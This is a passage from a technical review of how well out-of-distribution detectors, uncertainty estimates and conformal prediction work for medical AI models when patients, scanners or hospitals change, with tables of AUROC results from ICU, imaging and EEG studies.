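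The usual fixes help only a little. Results improved slowly as networks and training data grew, and the largest network tested still had more than 5% irreducible error. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar images the network later received.

### Replies to the criticism

"Irreducible" is too strong a word, because the oracle uses the features of only one layer, normally the last one before the output, and can only separate them with a straight boundary. An earlier layer may still contain information that is missing from that one.

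Some of the worst published failures may also be due to flaws in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, even though the training data for both the model and the detector included memos. The detector was therefore scored as wrong when it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC for the same documents rose to 0.911.

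This reply accounts for few detector failures, though. Balachandran looked for signs of the same fault in 24 standard pairs of test collections and found them in only one, which was probably just a hard pair. In 19 settings without the fault, a classifier with access to the labels could separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. Li and colleagues found much the same gap.

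A more practical reply is that a hospital needs to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, not which population the patient comes from. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested both questions on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One collection covered more than 2,300 people with normal or abnormal recordings, and the other covered 1,122 people who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They altered the recordings in ways that can happen by accident, such as swapping channels, changing the sampling rate or filtering out some frequencies.

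Detectors that relied on the diagnostic network mostly failed to spot the altered recordings. Detectors built on a separate generative model, which learns what recordings normally look like, did much better, especially with severe alterations. But in the two diagnostic tasks, both kinds of detector helped predict where the network would be wrong. Bomatter and Gouk explain that the network makes errors on difficult familiar recordings as well as unfamiliar ones, and that its uncertainty identifies the difficult ones. They recommend combining the signals from both kinds of detector. Li and colleagues therefore seem to be right about what the detectors measure, but a score that fails to detect unfamiliar recordings can still help in deciding which patients to defer.

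### Intensive care records

The largest test on ordinary patient records is by Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, which the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* published in 2025. They used two public American databases of intensive care patients, eICU with 54,826 patients and MIMIC-IV with 18,180. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose. They then tested 7 density models and 17 "post-hoc" detectors, which work on top of a trained predictor, with three types of network:

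- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind
- a ResNet, which adds shortcuts between layers
- a transformer, which weighs the inputs against one another

In the easier test, unfamiliar patients came from the other database. For each harder test, the researchers split a single database, treating one group as familiar (patients over 70, white patients or patients first admitted to the cardiac unit) and everyone else as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors.

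| Detector | Other database (trained on eICU) | Other database (trained on MIMIC-IV) | Ethnicity (eICU) | Care unit (MIMIC-IV) | Age (eICU) | Age (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (density) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Normalising flow (density) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis, MLP | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
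| Mahalanobis, transformer | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Maximum softmax, MLP | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Maximum softmax, ResNet | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Maximum softmax, transformer | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The best detectors recognised patients from the other database almost perfectly. For age, the best scores were 0.52 in eICU and 0.57 in MIMIC-IV. The best scores for ethnicity and care unit were 0.61 and 0.80. For sex, scores were close to 0.5 in both databases.

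The type of network mattered mostly for detectors that use the model's confidence. With an MLP trained on MIMIC-IV, maximum softmax had an AUROC of 0.13, so the model was usually more confident about patients from the other database than about patients from MIMIC-IV. The transformer was less overconfident, and all the detectors did better than chance with it in the cross-database tests. In a small demonstration with invented data, however, the transformer's confidence still grew in some directions away from the training data. No type of network helped much with age.

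Azizmalayeri and colleagues also multiplied one value in each patient's record by 10, 100 or 1,000. A misplaced decimal point would produce a tenfold error. For errors of that size, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.84 in eICU and 0.78 in MIMIC-IV. It compares how densely other records cluster around a patient's record with how densely they cluster around its nearest neighbours. With an MLP trained on eICU, the AUROC of maximum softmax fell from 0.41 at a factor of ten to 0.14 at a factor of 1,000, so larger errors made the model more confident.

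The near-perfect results may be less useful than they look. The inputs include how many measurements staff took, so the detectors may partly have detected differences in record-keeping between the databases. A hospital also rarely needs a detector to know that a model was trained on data from a different hospital.

The poor results for age may be less alarming too. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that the age groups probably overlap heavily, since many 65-year-olds in intensive care have much the same readings as 75-year-olds. They measured the mortality models' accuracy only on patients like those in the training data, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the younger patients got worse predictions. Missing these patients mattered only if their predictions were worse, and in that case a one-line rule based on recorded age would have found them all, which is a good argument for keeping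 written rules alongside detectors.

### Images, from the wrong organ to the wrong tumour

Images of entirely the wrong kind can be very easy to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from the medical AI company VUNO, used 61,143 images to test whether software could tell photographs of the retina from other images, such as chest X-rays, brain scans and pictures of skin. A deep network and a much simpler program both reached an AUROC of 1.000. The simpler program used 39 hand-designed measurements, and the most useful included how round the subject was and whether the corners of the picture were dark. It took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with at least 183 for the network.

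Both programs learned from examples of the wrong images as well as the right ones, which makes the task easier. The paper also lists the skin and bowel collections in its external test among its training sources, so the test provides little evidence of how well the programs detect kinds of image that nobody anticipated. This limitation hardly matters for a clinic that knows which wrong images it tends to receive.

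Subtler changes are much harder to detect, and the result depends on which layer of the network the detector uses. Researchers often apply the Mahalanobis distance to the second-to-last layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) argue in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* that, contrary to the common view, no single layer or combination of layers is best for medical images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *OpenMIBOOD*. They tested 24 detectors on models that recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance from the second-to-last layer with a version that combines distances from many layers.

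| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, second-to-last layer | AUROC, many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Same tumour type, different scanner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| | Other tumour types, often with a different scanner | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| | Cells from unrelated tests | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Same operation with smoke | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| | Similar operations with other instruments | 0.76 | 0.97 |
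| | Bowel polyps and eye surgery | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Brain MRI | Different scanner or type of MRI | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Strokes, brain tumours and CT scans | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | Heart and abdomen | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that scores from the version with many layers may mislead. Early layers respond to edges, shapes and colours, which change with the scanner and the staining. The detector's performance fell sharply on one set of slides that came from the same laboratory and scanner as the training data and differed only in the type of cell. It was nearly perfect on another set, where the scanner, laboratory and species had also changed, so it was mostly detecting equipment. It might well fail to flag a rare tumour on a slide scanned with the usual machine.

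It was also given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, from which it learned how much weight to give each layer. This fits the claim by Li and colleagues that nobody can pick out the relevant features without such examples. The researchers tuned the other 23 detectors' settings on unfamiliar images too, but those detectors still scored only 0.52 to 0.66 on the slides with other tumour types.

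The surgery results show that gross errors are not always easy to catch. Bowel polyps and eye operations look nothing like gallbladder surgery, yet the distance measured in the second-to-last layer did no better than chance at telling them apart, and most other detectors did worse. Newer detectors for skin and tissue images, such as CHILD and DIsoN, catch more of the subtle changes but still miss many.

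### Whether unfamiliar patients get worse predictions

On average, models make more errors on the inputs that detectors flag, at least in the few clinical studies that have checked. In the Dutch heart-valve study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues sorted each hospital's patients into ten equal groups, from the most to the least similar to the training data. At one hospital, the error rose gradually across the first nine groups and then jumped in the last. This is close to ideal for a detector, because a hospital could withhold the model from that tenth of patients and keep using it for the rest. Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), reports that predictions were also worse for unfamiliar patients when models were used to compare the quality of intensive care units and to predict falls.

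But detectors can also miss changes that make predictions worse. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used CT scans from 2,366 people with head and neck cancer to study models that predict outcomes such as survival and the return of the tumour. They trained 16 models, one for each combination of four outcomes and four scanner settings, such as slice thickness or exposure time. They trained each model on scans made with one range of a setting and tested it on scans from another range. Predictions generally got worse, though only modestly for overall survival.

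Detectors designed for diagnosis did badly on these scans. The energy score had an average AUROC of 0.41, so it tended to flag familiar scans more often than unfamiliar ones. A hospital relying on this score would have withheld the model more often from the patients for whom the model generally worked better.

Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative score that sums the differences between a patient's predicted risk over time and the average for the training patients. The differences keep their sign, so patients with a high predicted risk get high scores, but patients with an unusually low one don't. A hospital using the score would mostly defer the patients with the highest predicted risk. Deferral might be good for them, but the score is a poor test of whether their scans are unfamiliar to the model.

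### Changes that no input can reveal

There is one kind of error that a detector can't catch however well it works. The data on patients and outcomes have two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

A detector calculates its score from $x$ alone, so the share of patients it flags depends only on $P(x)$. If a new treatment changes $P(y \mid x)$ but not the inputs, every patient gets the same score as before.

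Suppose a heart surgery model predicts an average risk of death of 7.6% for 1,000 patients, but surgery has improved and only 28 of them die instead of the predicted 76. These are the rates from the last year of the EuroSCORE study. If the patients' records look the same as before, a detector set to flag 5% of them will flag about 50, as it did when the model was accurate. It can't show that the model now overestimates the risk for nearly everyone.

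A developer can sometimes make a change in treatment detectable by recording more data. If the new treatment is a drug and the detector reads the list of medicines, the inputs change along with the outcomes. But better surgical technique or earlier intervention by nurses may leave no trace in the data, so somebody has to wait for the outcomes and compare them with the predictions.

### Flagging harmless changes

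Detectors also flag patients for differences that don't affect the prediction. Suppose a model relies heavily on kidney function and ignores height, while its detector measures distance over both. If height and kidney function are uncorrelated, a patient whose height is four standard deviations from the average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least 16, and so does a patient whose kidney function is equally extreme. Only the second is at extra risk of a wrong answer. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* criticizes detectors that use only a patient's inputs for this reason, and proposes accounting for which variables matter for the outcome.

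Researchers disagree about what to do when the equipment changes. Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that works on images from another hospital to a detector that flags them. Developers design networks to give the same answer when irrelevant details of an image change, so a network's answers are a poor way to detect those changes. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, training a network to give low-confidence answers for unfamiliar images cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar things.

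Privacy rules and small datasets often make it hard to train a medical model that copes with every scanner, so Gutbrod and colleagues think that detecting a new scanner may do more good than trying to make the model robust to it. Their surgical videos show how difficult it is to decide which images a detector should flag. The detectors often missed moderate smoke, but the model's task was to name the instrument, and the smoke was frequently in parts of the picture without instruments. Missing the smoke was probably fine for that task, but it might not be for a model that identifies organs.

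In the UK mammography study, Google's AI still ranked women well on newer images, but it flagged far too many of them at the old threshold. A detector that rejected every image from a new machine would have sent all of those women back to human readers. Resetting the threshold took less work and kept the AI in use. When a detector suddenly starts flagging a large share of patients, it therefore seems better to find out what changed before deferring them all.

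### From benchmark scores to a clinic

If 20 of 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 12 true flags and 49 false ones, so about one flag in five is correct.

Catching 60% is already a good result. It requires an AUROC of about 0.91 if the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width. The next table shows the same calculation for some of the results above, again with 5% of familiar patients flagged.

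| AUROC | Example | Share of unfamiliar patients caught | Caught out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Best result for age, MIMIC-IV | 8% | 2 |
| 0.61 | Best result for ethnicity, eICU | 11% | 2 |
| 0.80 | Best result for care unit, MIMIC-IV | 32% | 6 |
| 0.91 | – | 60% | 12 |
| 0.97 | Mahalanobis with a ResNet, other database, eICU | 85% | 17 |

The effect on errors is even smaller. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of familiar patients and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The second column below shows the results if the hospital has ten times as many unfamiliar patients.

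| | 20 unfamiliar patients | 200 unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 12 | 120 |
| False flags | 49 | 40 |
| Model errors before deferral | 55 | 100 |
| Errors among flagged patients | 6 | 38 |
| Error rate before | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Error rate among patients not flagged | 5.2% | 7.4% |

With 20 unfamiliar patients, the hospital defers 61 people to remove 6 errors. Even a perfect detector would lower the error rate only to 5.0%, because 49 of the 55 errors are on familiar patients. With 200 unfamiliar patients, the hospital's detector removes more than a third of all errors. Screening is therefore most valuable where many patients are unfamiliar, although a hospital in that position should probably also ask the developer to adapt the model.

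An average can undervalue a detector, however. If an image archive sends an abdominal scan to lung software, the output is meaningless, and catching it may matter more than catching a borderline mistake. The case for using a detector to catch such errors is strong if it has been tested on the kinds of wrong image the hospital is likely to get. Checking an image's shape and colour takes almost no computation and produces few false alarms.

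### Watching the whole stream of patients

Defenders of detectors can also reply that a score too weak to use on a single patient may still reveal a change across a thousand. Suppose a hospital changes its equipment, and the detector separates new images from old ones with an AUROC of only 0.57. At the usual threshold it flags 8% of patients instead of 5%, which is useless for deciding whom to defer. But among 1,000 patients the hospital would normally expect about 50 flags and would rarely see more than 64 by chance, so about 80 flags would be a clear sign that something had changed.

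The model's own outputs can serve the same purpose. In the UK mammography study, Google's AI flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. A service that screened 500 women would expect about 32 flags at the first rate and 55 at the second, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce and that no single woman's mammogram could have shown. High flag rates also showed up within about two weeks at the two London services, whereas waiting for later cancers to confirm the problem would have taken years. Similarly, a hospital could track how often COMPOSER, the sepsis model, declines to answer.

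This kind of monitoring works for changes that affect most patients at once but does little for rare ones. In the example with 20 unfamiliar patients in 1,000, the detector produces 61 flags instead of the expected 50, and an ordinary month could easily produce that many. Identifying a patient with an unusual tumour requires a detector that works on single cases.

Monitoring inputs also has the same blind spot as detecting unusual ones. If a treatment changes patients' outcomes but not their records, the flag rate doesn't change. Monitoring outputs isn't always enough either, because some scores flag a fixed share of patients. The US Veterans Health Administration's score flags a tenth of patients by design, so only the outcomes could show that fewer of its flags were correct. A hospital needs to monitor inputs for an early warning and outcomes to find out whether the warning mattered.

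### What would settle it

A hospital could test whether a detector works for one of its models by running the detector silently. Staff would use the model as usual while the software recorded which patients it would have flagged. Once the outcomes were known, the hospital would compare the model's error rates among flagged and unflagged patients, a comparison most benchmarks leave out.

A hospital needs many patients to check whether a detector flags the inputs that cause errors. In the example with 20 unfamiliar patients, the model makes errors on 10% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 330 flagged patients, or around 5,400 patients in total. A large X-ray department could see that many in weeks, but a heart-valve centre would need years or the help of other centres.

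The detector should also catch more of the model's errors than simpler ways of deferring the same number of patients to clinicians, such as choosing them at random, applying a written rule or picking those the model is least certain about. The hospital should choose the threshold before the test begins and repeat the comparison after it changes scanners. If the model is wrong no more often about flagged patients than about others, the hospital could keep the detector to filter out images of the wrong organ and corrupted files, but stop using it to refer patients whose data look only slightly unusual.

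## Do uncertainty estimates hold when the data change?

The good results for abstention described so far came mostly from patients who resembled the training patients. A hospital also needs the model's confidence to fall on unfamiliar patients, scans from a new machine and corrupted records, but in many models confidence rises.

### Why confidence can rise as inputs get stranger

Take a logistic model with a single input *x*, such as a blood result on a scale where the average is 0. Its probability of disease is

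$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For a result of 2, the model gives 88% confidence. If someone misplaces the decimal point and enters 20, it gives more than 99.9999%. A hospital that defers every prediction below 90% confidence would defer the correct record and accept the corrupted one. Halving the logit, as developers might do to improve calibration, still leaves confidence for the corrupted record at 99.995%.

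The training data may have contained nothing near 20, but the formula extends the trend it learned between about −3 and 3. Sometimes the trend does hold that far out, and a patient with a truly extreme result is almost certainly ill. But the model would report the same confidence if the value were a typing error.

Neural networks with many inputs can behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLUs, very common units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The argument has three steps:

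1. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logit for diagnosis *k* is a simple linear formula, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.
2. Multiply all of a patient's values by a growing number $\alpha$. The patient's record moves away from the training data in a straight line, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
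3. In that region, the gap between two logits is $\alpha\,(v_j - v_k)\cdot x + (a_j - a_k)$, which grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of one diagnosis approaches 100%:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty}\; \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

This holds for almost any starting point unless two diagnoses have the same $v$ in a region, which would be very unusual in a normally trained network. Hein and colleagues point out that neither rescaling the logits nor adding a reject option solves the problem. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. Blood results have physical limits too, but a typing error can produce a value outside them.

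Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the result to records in which only one value becomes extreme, and to methods that combine several networks. They proved that the uncertainty scores of deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout stop changing as the value grows, whether developers measure entropy, mutual information or the spread of the predictions. The main condition is that the value affects every logit in the region where the record ends up.

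An uncertainty score that stops changing can still be high. Suppose that for an extreme value, six of ten networks predict a 100% probability of death and four predict 0%. The average is 60% and the entropy is 0.97 bits, so a clinician would see the case. If all ten predict 0%, the entropy is zero. An ensemble therefore helps only if its members extrapolate differently, and there is little reason to expect that when they were trained on the same records.

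Some methods partly fix this. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every class the same probability on images of random noise. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data, and proves that confidence can't then become arbitrarily high. For medical records, a simple range check would catch many of the same errors by rejecting impossible values, such as a heart rate of 800.

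### The study that raised the alarm in medicine

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether these problems appear in real hospital records. The study used 21,139 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III (an earlier version of the Boston database MIMIC-IV) and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. Its models predicted death in hospital from 588 summaries of 14 measurements in the first 48 hours of data, such as the highest heart rate or the number of glucose tests.

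The team compared a single neural network, a recalibrated version of it, logistic regression, Monte Carlo dropout, a form of variational inference called Bayes by Backprop, three kinds of ensemble, and two simple density models. One kind of ensemble was "anchored", meaning that training pulls each network towards a different random starting point to keep the networks diverse. Most of the mortality models had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, but Bayes by Backprop reached only 0.61 to 0.63.

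In the first test, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 different inputs. They then measured how well uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the originals. For most methods, the AUROC fell as the corruption grew and ended far below 0.5, so a hospital using these scores would have been more likely to defer the original records than the corrupted ones. The density models, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop were the exceptions, but Bayes by Backprop predicted deaths too badly to be useful.

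In the second test, the researchers removed one group of patients from the training data and checked whether the model was less certain about them. The table shows some of the MIMIC-III groups, with the AUROC for predicting deaths in each group after its removal from training. It leaves out Bayes by Backprop.

| Group removed from training | Inputs that differed significantly | AUROC for deaths in the group |
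|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | 0.34–0.47 |
| Planned admissions | 64% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | 59% | 0.71–0.75 |
| Acute kidney failure | 57% | 0.77–0.78 |
| Black patients | 51% | 0.83–0.85 |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 0.81 |

Uncertainty reliably identified only the newborns. Flagging them was useful because the models did worse than guessing on them, but the training data contained only adults, and a rule based on age would also have caught every newborn.

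For several other groups, failing to detect the change did little harm. Predictions for Black patients and patients with planned admissions were about as good as for everyone else, although the models had not been trained on such patients. Moving models between the two databases also did little harm. Most kept an AUROC of at least 0.84, so deferring every patient from the other database would have wasted useful predictions.

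The emergency admissions are worrying because predictions for them were clearly worse and the uncertainty scores identified them barely better than chance. But emergency patients made up about 87% of the data, so the models were trained on only the remaining 13%. This small training set may explain some of the fall in accuracy. The evidence from corrupted records is stronger, because the uncertainty scores for them moved in the wrong direction.

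An earlier paper, which shares two of its three authors with *Trust Issues*, helps explain why abstention can still look good in ordinary tests. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) found that ensembles were the best method for ranking errors among familiar patients but poor at flagging unfamiliar ones. They also warn about rare outcomes. Because only 13% of the MIMIC-III patients died, a model mostly learns to predict survival with confidence, and a rule that defers uncertain cases will defer a large share of the patients who die.

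In their 2023 intensive care benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a plain network also became more confident on corrupted records, while a transformer was less overconfident. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their proof extends to GELUs, smoother units that have replaced ReLUs in many language models.

### Abstention after a change of scanner, image or country

Three imaging studies give a more favourable view, though the changes they tested differ greatly in size and realism.

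The best result comes from prostate radiotherapy at Uppsala University Hospital, where staff take a new MRI scan at each session and adjust the treatment while the patient lies on the table. Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues trained a network to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum, and estimated its uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per scan (*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, 2026). They then gave it scans of 10 healthy volunteers taken with a different type of MRI. Average mutual information perfectly separated the volunteers' scans from the patients'.

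The network did much worse on the volunteers' scans, so these were the right scans to flag. Its overlap with the expert's outline fell from 86% to 65% for the prostate and from 95% to 78% for the bladder. But the change was large, and staff could probably have spotted it from the scanner settings. The scans differed in contrast, the volunteers had healthy prostates, and the patients' drinking schedule had given them larger bladders. van Lente and colleagues recommend testing other scan settings, severe imaging faults and other patient groups before drawing general conclusions.

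Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, tested a subtler change, in image resolution. They trained an ensemble of five networks on 837 digestive tract images at one resolution and tested it on 5,909 at other resolutions. The AUROC for finding abnormalities was 0.72, compared with 0.99 when they split the same collection at random.

After the data changed, uncertainty still helped identify errors, but much less than it did after the random split. Accuracy rose from 68% on all the images to 85% on the quarter with the lowest entropy. Deferring the other three-quarters therefore removed about 88% of the errors, while deferring the same number at random would have removed 75%. After the random split, the quarter with the lowest entropy contained no errors.

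Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images. The ensemble still missed 39% of the abnormal images in the quarter it was most certain about. The team also tested images of the larynx. Predictions in the most certain quarter were all correct, but that quarter included only about 18 of 73 patients.

It is hard to tell how realistic this change was. Different resolutions are common in practice, but here the images at different resolutions may also have shown different parts of the body or come from different equipment. The ensemble was also trained on far fewer images than after the random split. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and say it can't replace a test at several hospitals.

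An older benchmark used the most realistic change of the three. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained 12 methods on 35,126 American eye photographs and tested them on 2,929 from India, which were noisier and came from different patients and cameras. The table shows the results when four of the methods deferred their least certain 70% of images.

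| Method | Accuracy, US: all images | Accuracy, US: 70% deferred | Accuracy, India: all images | Accuracy, India: 70% deferred | AUROC, India: all images | AUROC, India: 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
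| Ensemble with variational inference | 87.8% | 96.7% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Without deferral, all four models ranked the Indian patients well, and nearly all 12 methods met the British standard for automated screening. A hospital that checked only the AUROC at this stage would have approved them. But with deferral, the AUROC fell for 10 of the 12 methods, because the remaining images included confident mistakes, which put patients at the wrong end of the ranking.

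Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referring cases by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. The results were slightly better when measured by accuracy. The deep ensemble's error rate fell from 12.5% to 9.9% in India, but the same amount of referral cut it from 9.7% to 2.1% in the US. Variational inference performed best in India despite being one of the weaker methods in the US, so a developer choosing by the US results would probably have picked a different method.

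An easier test in the same benchmark used 3,524 photographs of severe disease and models trained only on healthy eyes and mild or moderate disease. Abstention worked here, and Monte Carlo dropout made no errors once it had deferred about half the images. But severe retinopathy mostly shows more pronounced signs of the same kind as moderate disease, so these images were unfamiliar but not especially difficult.

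### Why the conformal guarantee lapses

Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that a new patient's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration patients' scores. This assumption fails at a new hospital where the model does worse and true diagnoses tend to get higher scores. If 30% of true diagnoses score above the old cut-off, the prediction sets contain the correct one for only 70% of patients, regardless of the rate the developer promised.

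The guarantee can also fail when only the prevalence of each disease changes. Suppose a skin model's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with harmless moles and 70% of patients with melanoma. If 80% of patients have harmless moles and 20% have melanoma, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 90% of all patients, which meets the 90% guarantee. At a cancer clinic where half the patients have melanoma, the figure falls to 82.5%.

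In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found both problems in real images. In a collection of images of seven skin conditions, the prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis at the promised rate overall, but too rarely for melanoma and more often than promised for ordinary moles. They also trained networks to detect tumour tissue, using slides from three clinics, and tested them on slides from two others. The guarantee held at the original clinics but failed at the new ones, and it also failed when they changed the mix of tumour and healthy tissue.

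*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the largest drop in containment rate. It tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a target rate of 90%. The rate was 80% to 98% on patients from the Indian hospital that supplied the training data, but 21% to 25% on 97 patients from Boston.

This was an extreme change. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data, and the disease was much rarer, at 24% of patients instead of 63%. The models ranked the Boston patients about as well as guessing. No hospital should use a model under such conditions, but the sets gave little warning. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single answer and was right for 24% of them. Another model, XGBoost, produced an empty set for about half the patients, which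 would at least have sent them to a clinician. It answered for the other 46 and was right for 22.

A good containment rate on validation data may not predict the rate on other data either. In a COVID-19 case study on tabular data, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports rates of 84% to nearly 100% on validation data and 12% to 100% on later test data.

### What reweighting can restore

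If a hospital knows how its patients differ from the calibration patients, it can give more weight to the calibration patients who resemble its own. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ measure how common a patient like *x* is among the calibration patients and at the new hospital. The cut-off is then the smallest *q* for which

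$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of calibration patient *i*, and $\alpha$ is again the permitted error rate. When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 65, but only half of the new hospital's patients are. If age is the only difference, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighting makes the cut-off less stable, because it now depends heavily on the 20 older patients. The weighted sample is about as informative as 64 equally weighted patients.

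Reweighting has three requirements. The hospital must know the weights or estimate them well, which is easy for age but difficult for a whole scan. The calibration data must include some patients of every kind that the new hospital sees, because reweighting can't make up for a missing group. The relationship between inputs and outcome must also stay the same, so reweighting can't correct for a better treatment that changes outcomes for similar patients.

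If only the disease frequencies have changed, Mehrtens and colleagues suggest using past patient records to estimate the new frequencies and weighting the calibration cases to match. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers a wider range of changes, including some changes in how inputs relate to the outcome. The developer doesn't need to know the exact weights, but must choose in advance a family of formulas that includes them. A family based on age and scanner type, for instance, wouldn't cover a new treatment.

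The simplest fix is to collect new calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the promised rate at the new clinics by using 1,000 labelled images from them. A large hospital could collect enough cases of a common disease, but it might need years for a rare one.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, try to avoid the need to label new data by using the model's own predictions as stand-in labels. The prediction sets then contained the correct label more often, though still less often than before the data changed, and they were larger. The method was tested on handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects, so its value in medicine is unknown.

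Even a restored guarantee may not ensure that the answers the hospital uses are correct. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a test with two possible answers and a 90% target. The method meets the target if 90% of patients get a set with both answers and the other 10% get a single wrong one, but then every answer the hospital used would be wrong.

They recommend setting a confidence threshold $\lambda$ with a direct guarantee about the patients the model answers for:

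$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The developer also chooses how likely this guarantee is to hold, because the calibration sample might be unrepresentative by chance. Guaranteeing high accuracy can require thousands of calibration images, and this method too requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients.

### Medical language models

Unfamiliar data is harder to define for language models, because users can ask about any illness in any words and leave out any details. Researchers have mostly tested whether these models decline to answer when they should, and whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

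In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) and other models, including the open Qwen family, on multiple-choice questions from two medical collections. The questions came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. A model that recognised missing information should have become much less certain when the details were removed.

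Adding the option to abstain affected uncertainty much more than removing details from the question did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Offering abstention explicitly is worthwhile because it takes no extra effort, but an option that makes a model less certain even when the question is complete will also cause unnecessary deferrals. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, since its uncertainty didn't always rise when it could abstain.

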